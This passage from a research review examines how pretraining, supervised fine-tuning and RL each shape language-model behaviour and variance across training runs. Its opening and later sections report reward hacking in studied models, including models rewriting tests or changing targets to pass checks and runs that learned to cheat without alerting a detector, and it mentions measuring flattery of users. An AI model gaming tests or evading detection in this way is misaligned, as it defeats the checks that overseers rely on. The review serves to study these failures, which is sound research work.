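Comparing direct RL with SFT followed by RL changes two things at once, because the SFT examples taught the models a good deal about honest solutions as well as showing them cheats. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on three smaller models, keeping the number of SFT examples at 2,000 and varying the share of cheats between 5, 10 and 20 percent. More cheats led to earlier cheating in RL. For Llama-3.2-3B, all three versions eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent, so the SFT data mainly affected the timing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the version with 5 percent cheats levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19 percent, while the versions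 with more cheats reached 45 to 52 percent. It is unclear whether much longer training would eliminate this difference.

SFT may also influence how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started cheating only after SFT, almost always rewrote the test, as in some of the o4-mini examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from RL alone, always changed the target. However, these are different models, so the contrast might not come from the SFT data.

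One experiment suggests that preparing a model more conservatively for reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses. It used three values of β, a coefficient that holds the model more closely to its earlier behaviour as it increases. It then trained each version online against a learned reward and measured how far that reward exceeded real accuracy on GSM8K. The total excess was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

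This is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues report only one result for each β, and three results would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of a KL penalty during the online phase, so the versions differed in more than their starting point. The proposed explanation is that conservative training leaves the model with too little variety, but policy entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three starting models. The paper's derivation also implies that entropy should rise with β, which is the opposite of the proposed effect.

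### SFT can narrow what RL explores

There is better evidence that SFT changes how RL searches. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints while pretraining a 1B model on 50 billion tokens. They compared RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from each checkpoint, using the same mathematical questions. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A rise in pass@1 means the model is more reliable, while a rise in pass@32 means it finds a correct answer to more questions within 32 attempts.

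On the same questions, the same RL method raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from the pretrained checkpoint, but raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when SFT came first. RL therefore widened the range of problems the first model could solve and narrowed it for the second. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers about an earlier version of the work, suggests that this is because SFT has already trained the model on a solution to each question, so RL mostly refines what the model has learned instead of finding new approaches.

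On GSM8K, RL alone nevertheless did about as well as SFT followed by RL on pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32, when starting from checkpoints after about 10 billion tokens. The starting model affected the direction in which RL moved the scores more than it affected the final scores. On harder competition problems, RL alone did not catch up with the versions that had SFT.

The results also depend on how many solutions the SFT data includes for each question, which was one in this comparison. With all of the roughly 23 available solutions, SFT alone did better on pass@8 and pass@32 than either RL or SFT followed by RL, so SFT doesn't have to narrow a model if its examples are varied enough.

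How long SFT lasts may also matter. *SignalReasoner* (Sun, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,542 worked solutions, many of them about wireless signal processing, and then applied RL to problems from that field. During SFT, the loss on held-out examples fell from 1.01 to about 0.68, then rose to 0.71. Starting RL from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one. Sun attributes this to too much SFT, which concentrated the model on one style of answer and left RL too little variety to explore. This is plausible, but Sun gives no figures for the comparison and did not measure whether variety fell.

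In the same experiments, the benefit of SFT depended on the RL algorithm. Starting from the earlier SFT checkpoint instead of the base model raised final accuracy from 34.6 to 39.1 percent with one variant of GRPO and from 34.9 to 37.8 percent with another, but made no difference with GRPO itself. The test had 800 questions, so these gains are only about one to two standard errors, and the apparent dependence on the algorithm may be partly noise.

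A better starting model can keep its advantage after RL, at least in runs of ordinary length, even when RL improves it less than a weaker one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied the same RL recipe to agents that had only imitated expert demonstrations and to agents that had also learned from the consequences of their own actions. The second group scored higher after RL on all three benchmarks. The gap between the groups grew during RL in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and shrank in some other cases, but it never reversed.

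### How early RL can start and what survives it

The checkpoints that Bansal and colleagues saved also show when a pretrained model becomes a reliable starting point for RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. RL raised this to about 18 percent with some seeds, but other seeds hardly improved for checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens. The researchers ran four seeds at these early checkpoints and reported the best one, so 18 percent is better than a typical result.

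Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had nearly identical reward curves during training. On new problems, the first run improved on both pass@1 and pass@32, while the second barely improved on pass@1 and got worse on pass@32. The blog post suggests that the second run had learned superficial patterns.

This instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, when the model could produce better responses to learn from. Pretraining therefore affects how much the RL seed matters, as well as what RL learns. This result fits the contrast between agents that start from scratch and language models that start with a competent policy, and here only the checkpoint changes, with the algorithm and tasks held fixed.

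More pretraining on relevant text helped RL more than a larger model did. Bansal and colleagues compared a 1B model pretrained on 50 billion tokens with a 4B model trained on the same tokens and a 1B model trained on 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics. The 4B model scored higher on competition problems before RL but gained no more from RL than the original 1B model. The 1B model given extra mathematics gained substantially more. In general, checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL also had higher pass@k afterwards.

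Sampling more responses per question did not make up for starting from a weaker checkpoint. Raising the number of responses from 5 to 64 made the model learn faster per question, but its peak performance was usually similar. This was true even on a set of questions that the starting model seldom answered correctly.

RL on mathematics also left much of the pretrained model unchanged. Scores on six general tests were essentially the same after RL, whereas SFT lowered them by an average of 4 to 8 points. A pretraining habit that doesn't affect the reward may also survive RL, as the maze agents' first preferences survived training on a second goal.

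*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) looked for this kind of persistence in safety-relevant behaviour by changing how a model's pretraining text portrays AI systems. Post-training dampened the effects on the model's alignment but did not remove them, which is evidence that later stages don't simply overwrite what pretraining taught about how an AI behaves. Post-training can include any stage after pretraining, so this result doesn't show how much RL alone would remove.

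### Strategies the starting model rarely or never showed

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested whether RL can only choose among complete behaviours that the starting model already produces. If so, pretraining and SFT would fix the whole range of possible outcomes. The test used a small artificial language in which the researchers could check every step a model took.

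The language has 20 symbols and a set of rules, each of which pairs a symbol with a string and allows either to replace the other. In pretraining, a model read long chains of single replacements. In RL, it received a string and had to reduce it to one target symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final symbol and on whether the steps were in the right format, but not on whether each step was valid. On the harder problems, reducing the string one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens, so solving them required a shortcut.

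A valid shortcut combines several rules in one step. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". A model that rewrites "bae" directly as "a" saves space without breaking the rules. The pretraining data contained no steps of this kind.

Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although its RL training had included only easier ones. Early in RL, it mostly used single rules. Steps that combined rules became more common from around update 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about update 12,500, so a checkpoint from the first few thousand updates would have shown little of the final strategy.

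No successes in 32,768 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 11,000, so a solution may still have been possible. Even without a complete solution to a hard problem, RL could reinforce a single shortcut on an easier one, which made that shortcut common enough to combine with others later. This can move the policy far from the starting model.

Training only on successes worked less well. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses from the model, discards the failures and imitates the rest. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it picked up many invalid shortcuts. GRPO also uses the failures. If k₊ of n successful responses and k₋ of the G − n failed ones contain some kind of step, GRPO changes the probability of that step roughly in proportion to

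k₊/n − k₋/(G − n).

Suppose an invalid shortcut occurs in two of four successes and three of four failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so the model learns to copy the shortcut from the two that contain it.

The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining. They used SFT to teach it to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, then applied RL with a limit on length. After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in four increasingly difficult groups, with 16 attempts per problem. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model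 also correctly applied a shortcut that neither SFT nor RL had required. Qwen3-4B may have seen similar logic in pretraining, so the experiment with the artificial language is stronger evidence that the steps were new.

These results rule out the strictest version of inheritance, in which RL only redistributes probability among finished solutions that the model could already produce with reasonable effort, but they still leave a large role for pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining chains contained several reductions in a row. With few such sequences, RL never reliably discovered the shortcuts. With more of them, it discovered shortcuts earlier and used them more. When the reductions were instead scattered through the chains, RL did much worse, even though the total number of reductions and the model's exposure to each rule were about the same, so finding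 the new strategy depended on how the basic steps were arranged in the pretraining data.

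## Whether the stage or the source of its data makes the difference

The experiments so far differ in their starting models, tasks and amounts of training, so comparing their variances directly can't show how the stages rank. Unlike pretraining runs, RL runs usually start from the same checkpoint, which limits how far apart they can end up. If training moves at most 5 percent of a model's probability on a prompt from some responses to others, two runs from the same checkpoint can differ by at most 10 percent on that prompt. Two separately pretrained networks have no such limit. RL could therefore magnify a small disturbance more than pretraining does and still show the smaller variance.

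The measurement scale also affects how much runs appear to differ. Suppose that changing the seed can shift the log-odds of some behaviour by 0.5 in either direction. If the behaviour normally occurs in half of the responses, its rate will range from 38 to 62 percent across runs. If it normally occurs in 99 percent of them, the same shift gives a range of only 98.4 to 99.4 percent. A stage that ends with near-perfect scores will therefore look stable on those scores, even if the seed shifts the log-odds as much as it does in other stages.

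One partial remedy is to compare the spread between runs with how much training changes the scores. In *DAGent*, scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds and RL raised them by 6 to 10 points, so the spread was roughly a fifth to a third of the gain. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned scored about 50 points above guessing on MNLI and within 1.2 points of each other. SFT looks far more stable than RL by this measure on MNLI, but the same models differed widely on HANS.

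### Splitting the variance between two stages

A better design varies the seed at both stages. An experimenter pretrains several models with different seeds, then puts each of them through the later stage several times. If Y is a final model's score and S is its pretraining seed, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)].

The first part is how much the average result differs between pretrained models, and the second is how much later runs differ when they start from the same pretrained model.

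The figures in the following example are invented. Three pretrained models each go through RL four times, and a tester records the percentage of prompts on which each final model flatters the user.

| Pretraining seed | Results of four RL runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 18, 14, 16 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 31, 25, 27, 29 | 28 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 20, 22, 16, 18 | 19 | 6.7 |

The variance between RL runs is 6.7. The variance of the three means is 44.3, but 6.7/4, or 1.7, of that comes from luck in RL that averaging four runs doesn't remove. Subtracting it leaves 42.7 for the pretraining seed, about 86 percent of the total variance. A laboratory with only the first pretrained model would measure a standard deviation of 2.6 points and might think its recipe quite reproducible, but repeating the whole recipe would give a standard deviation of 7 points.

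Three pretrained models are too few for a precise estimate. The standard deviation of the three means is 6.7, and if such means are normally distributed, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 42. Adding RL runs would hardly narrow that interval, so a more precise estimate needs more pretraining runs, which are more expensive.

The first part of the variance doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone either, because RL might amplify a small difference between three pretrained models that had behaved almost identically. To check for this, the experimenter has to measure the behaviour before and after RL.

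### Two studies that varied both seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, changing the initial weights and the order of the text. In one experiment they froze each network and trained a small classifier on top of it five times, with different seeds, to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Accuracy was fairly consistent across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 percent with a spread of 1.2 points, but gender bias varied widely. Sellam and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual proportions of men and women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

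They attribute some of that range to the classifier's training and a large part to pretraining. The design makes this result more likely, because the network was frozen while the small classifier was trained. In ordinary fine-tuning, where all the weights can change, the later seed might matter more.

The experiment also tested whether late training can correct the bias. Sellam and colleagues trained each network for another 50,000 steps on text in which they randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar words. This added only 2.5 percent to the original two million steps, but it lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 and narrowed the range across seeds to between 0.0 and 0.4. They also pretrained 25 new networks on the altered text, which gave an average of 0.19. The late correction therefore achieved about 70 percent of the reduction that came from using the altered text throughout.

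It is unclear whether starting early helped, because the difference between 0.26 and 0.19 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the seeds had been the only source of chance, the p-value would have been 0.005. Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 60 occupations, so testing more occupations would probably do more to settle the question than adding training runs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used a similar design for reward models. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out examples like those in training, the reward models' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

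The reward models agreed much less when they had to choose the best of 16 responses from a language model. The table shows how often two of them chose the same response, which would happen 6 percent of the time by chance.

| Size of reward model | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Dialogue, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
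| 220M | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770M | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3B | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

At every size, reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less often than those with the same one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, mainly because reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed less. At 3 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed led to a different choice of summary 43 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the pretraining seed changed too. The fine-tuning seed might matter still more in larger models, but three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

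Reward models with different pretraining seeds make different mistakes, so averaging their scores should cancel more of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using ensembles of five 3B reward models to choose among 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the unimproved model 90.0 percent of the time when the five had different pretraining seeds, 87.3 percent when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model was used instead. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, and it might share the ensembles' errors. A separate judge, Google's PaLM 2, confirmed the advantage of varied pretraining for summaries but found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for dialogue.

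Results were similar when the ensembles supplied the reward for RL, but the size of the benefit varied. With the weakest KL penalty on the summary task, policies trained with 770M ensembles reached a reward of 2.04 on the larger judge's scale when pretraining varied, compared with 1.56 when only fine-tuning varied. At 3B, the rewards were 2.37 and 2.36. Eisenstein and colleagues favour varied pretraining overall, after taking into account how far each policy moved from its starting point, which these figures leave out.

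RL also made the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs less similar as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. RL moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the preference data, where that data no longer determines the scores. Differences between reward models that come from pretraining can therefore lead to differences between the policies trained with them.

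All the reward models shared some errors. On the summary task, RL with an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, and every reward model in the ensemble favoured long summaries. On the dialogue task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists. After RL, roughly half of the responses were lists with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble, so the increase in lists depended partly on the seed.

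These two studies count against simply ranking pretraining as the least path-dependent stage. Repeated pretraining runs may reach nearly the same loss, but their seeds still affected behaviour after further training, and for the reward models they clearly increased disagreement beyond what later seeds produced. The comparison is uneven because a new pretraining seed changed much more than a later seed did. It changed all the initial weights and, for T5, also which part of the corpus the model was trained on, since no run covered all of it. The later stage was also supervised in both studies, so neither can show how much pretraining seeds matter compared with RL seeds.

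### Supervised fine-tuning that follows the RL gradient

SFT can also train a model on its own outputs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT on a model's own successful outputs follows the same gradient as REINFORCE, a simple RL method, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a model samples N responses, of which N₊ succeed. REINFORCE estimates its gradient as

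(1/N) Σ r_i ∇ log p(y_i | x_i).

Failures have a reward of 0 and drop out of the sum, so this equals

(N₊/N) × (average of ∇ log p(y_i | x_i) over the successes).

That average is the direction SFT would follow if it trained on the successes. With three successes in ten responses, the RL update has the same direction as the SFT update but is 0.3 times as large.

In the earlier example, where the model uses the good methods A and B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and the bad method C the rest of the time, SFT towards an equal mix of A and B raised B's logit more than A's. If the dataset instead consists of the model's own successes, it contains A twice as often as B, so the target is two thirds A and one third B. The updates to the logits become 0.47 for A, 0.23 for B and −0.70 for C, which are the policy-gradient values of 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21 divided by 0.3. A's lead over B therefore grows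 as it does in RL, even though the training method is still SFT.

The match is exact only for the first update on a fresh batch. If the model fits the batch completely before it samples again, A ends up with two thirds of the probability and B with one third, the same ratio as before. Training then doesn't systematically widen A's lead, but the lead still changes by chance. With 100 successes per round, A's share would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across seeds after five rounds. After enough rounds, one method would disappear. Because the chance changes in A's share average out to zero, B would disappear in two thirds of runs and A in the other third.

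GRPO would not drift like this once the model always succeeded, because equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero, whereas SFT on successes would keep updating the model. On this calculation, SFT on a model's own outputs can be more path dependent than GRPO, a common form of RL.

Keeping old data counteracts the drift. The procedure that Corrêa and colleagues tested also trains on the successes of earlier versions of the model. Viewed as RL, this gives each old example a weight equal to its probability under the old model divided by its probability under the current one. If method B's probability has fallen from 10 to 2 percent, an old example of B has a weight of 5, which pulls the model back towards B.

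In their experiment, Qwen3-4B attempted 1,000 planning problems of each of three kinds. They kept the shortest valid plan for each problem the model had solved, fine-tuned the model on those plans, and repeated the process for five rounds. On Blocksworld, where the model must rearrange stacks of blocks, the average number of solved problems rose from 52 to 154. The reported uncertainty, apparently a standard deviation over three runs, was 6.3 problems for the unchanged model and 2.9 after the fifth round, so training on self-generated data did not make the scores of these runs diverge. But the filter selects for valid plans, so it is unsurprising that the runs solved similar numbers of problems, and they may still have differed in how they solved them.

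SFT can also mix the two sources of data. In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes a response to a factual question, and the trainer replaces the answer in that response if the answer is wrong. Only the words of the answer count towards the loss. Training therefore corrects an early mistake, although the surrounding text comes from the model. A right answer stays as the model wrote it, so if a question has several acceptable answers, training reinforces the one the model already tends to give.

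Even pretraining can come to resemble RL over several generations of models, because users' choices about which outputs to share act like an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues point out that users tend to share the outputs that worked, and that developers later train new models on web text containing them.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset

Offline RL agents learn only from recorded experience, whereas RL agents usually collect their own. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four offline algorithms on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and of a robot arm in two manipulation tasks. Each algorithm estimated the advantage A of the recorded actions differently. The policy then learned to imitate those actions, each weighted by exp(αA) up to a limit, so that better actions counted more. This last step was therefore a weighted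 form of SFT.

The experiments covered 64 combinations of the learning rate and α, with five seeds for each. The variance of the success rate across seeds, averaged over the 64 combinations, was between 0.001 and 0.006 for every algorithm and task. That corresponds to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points.

Much of this variance could be test noise. The study used ten evaluation episodes per run. At a success rate of 50 percent, ten independent episodes alone would give a variance of 0.025, well above the reported figures, so the study presumably ran ten episodes for each of several goals. Even fifty episodes would give 0.005, about as much as the total variance that Töpperwien and colleagues found.

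The runs also had little opportunity to diverge. Training had four phases, and every run began each later phase from the same selected checkpoint. In the final phase, the five seeds differed only in which recorded data they sampled and which goals they paired with that data. The averages include settings that hardly worked, where success rates near zero left little room for variation. These figures can't be compared with the variance of agents that learn from scratch, and the study had no matching runs in which the agents collected their own data.

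Two other results in the study show that training on fixed data can still be sensitive to its details. In the smaller maze, 66 and 59 percent of settings came within a tenth of the best success rate for two algorithms, compared with only 3 percent for the other two. Töpperwien and colleagues also compared their restarts with uninterrupted training. For the GCIQL algorithm, the two procedures ranked the 64 settings almost identically at the first evaluation, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation later fell to about −0.2. The best settings had come to depend on how earlier training had gone, although the dataset never changed. For QRL, another algorithm, the later correlations stayed between 0.36 and 0.51, so the effect depends on the algorithm.

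Nikishin and colleagues also found that early training can do lasting damage to the network itself, even when the data are good. A full test of the feedback loop would start two sets of runs from the same checkpoint. Each run in the first set would learn from its own responses, while all the runs in the second would learn from the recorded responses of a single run. The second set would learn from somewhat outdated data, which could itself affect the results, so the algorithm would have to correct for that.

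### Three explanations that don't depend on the stage

In RL, unlike the other stages, the model generates its own data, the reward usually leaves much of its behaviour unspecified, and runs are often too short to converge. Any of these could make runs differ, and each would do so in SFT or pretraining too. An experimenter could tell these causes apart by taking a set of runs that behave differently and changing them, because the results would depend on which cause was responsible.

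| Explanation | All runs train on the same frozen data | The loss or reward also covers the behaviour | Training continues for much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated data | Differences shrink | Differences shrink | Differences persist or grow |
| An objective that leaves behaviour open | Little change | Differences shrink | Differences persist |
| Too little training | Little change | Depends on how fast the model learns it | Differences shrink |

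The argument that self-generated data makes training more path-dependent rests mostly on the theory of lock-in. The closest example in language models is in *HACKTRACE*, where some runs discovered how to cheat without alerting a detector and others never did. But runs can differ without a feedback loop, as BERT models did on HANS after training on a fixed dataset. Runs with a feedback loop can also end up alike. All five seeds of each model that Wu and Tang trained ended up cheating in the same way. Self-generated data probably matters most when the decisive behaviour is rare at first or when other behaviours earn the same reward.

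What the objective leaves open explains more of the evidence than the stage or the data source does, because it predicts where models will differ within each stage. Pretraining runs reach similar losses but differ on individual answers, and fine-tuned BERT models perform similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS. Sellam and colleagues found models with similar accuracy but different levels of gender bias, and Eisenstein and colleagues found reward models with similar ordinary test accuracy that chose different best responses. In RL, the group-conversation models that Mendi and Bent trained made decisions of similar quality but differed in how far their reasoning affected those decisions. A narrow reward can make models more alike. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries only for being consistent with the source, all their reward models led to short, unspecific summaries, and varying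 the pretraining seeds helped little.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, some runs differ in what training rewards. In *HACKTRACE*, most runs without a penalty earned the reward by cheating, while others collapsed and earned almost nothing. Second, many behaviours that the objective leaves open still turn out alike, such as the direction of emergent misalignment across seeds. A shared starting model or the network's inductive biases may lead runs to the same behaviour even when the objective allows them to differ.

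Several differences between runs can be explained by too little training. Mosbach and colleagues removed most of the variation in BERT's scores by correcting the optimiser and training for longer, and larger Pythia models with different seeds became more alike over most of pretraining. In *HACKTRACE*, most of the differences in how often models submitted no code disappeared as the runs continued. But Pythia models with different seeds agreed no more on multiple-choice answers at the end of pretraining than they had early on. If RL runs already favour different methods that are equally rewarded, more training should push them further apart, because each run should become more locked in to its own method.
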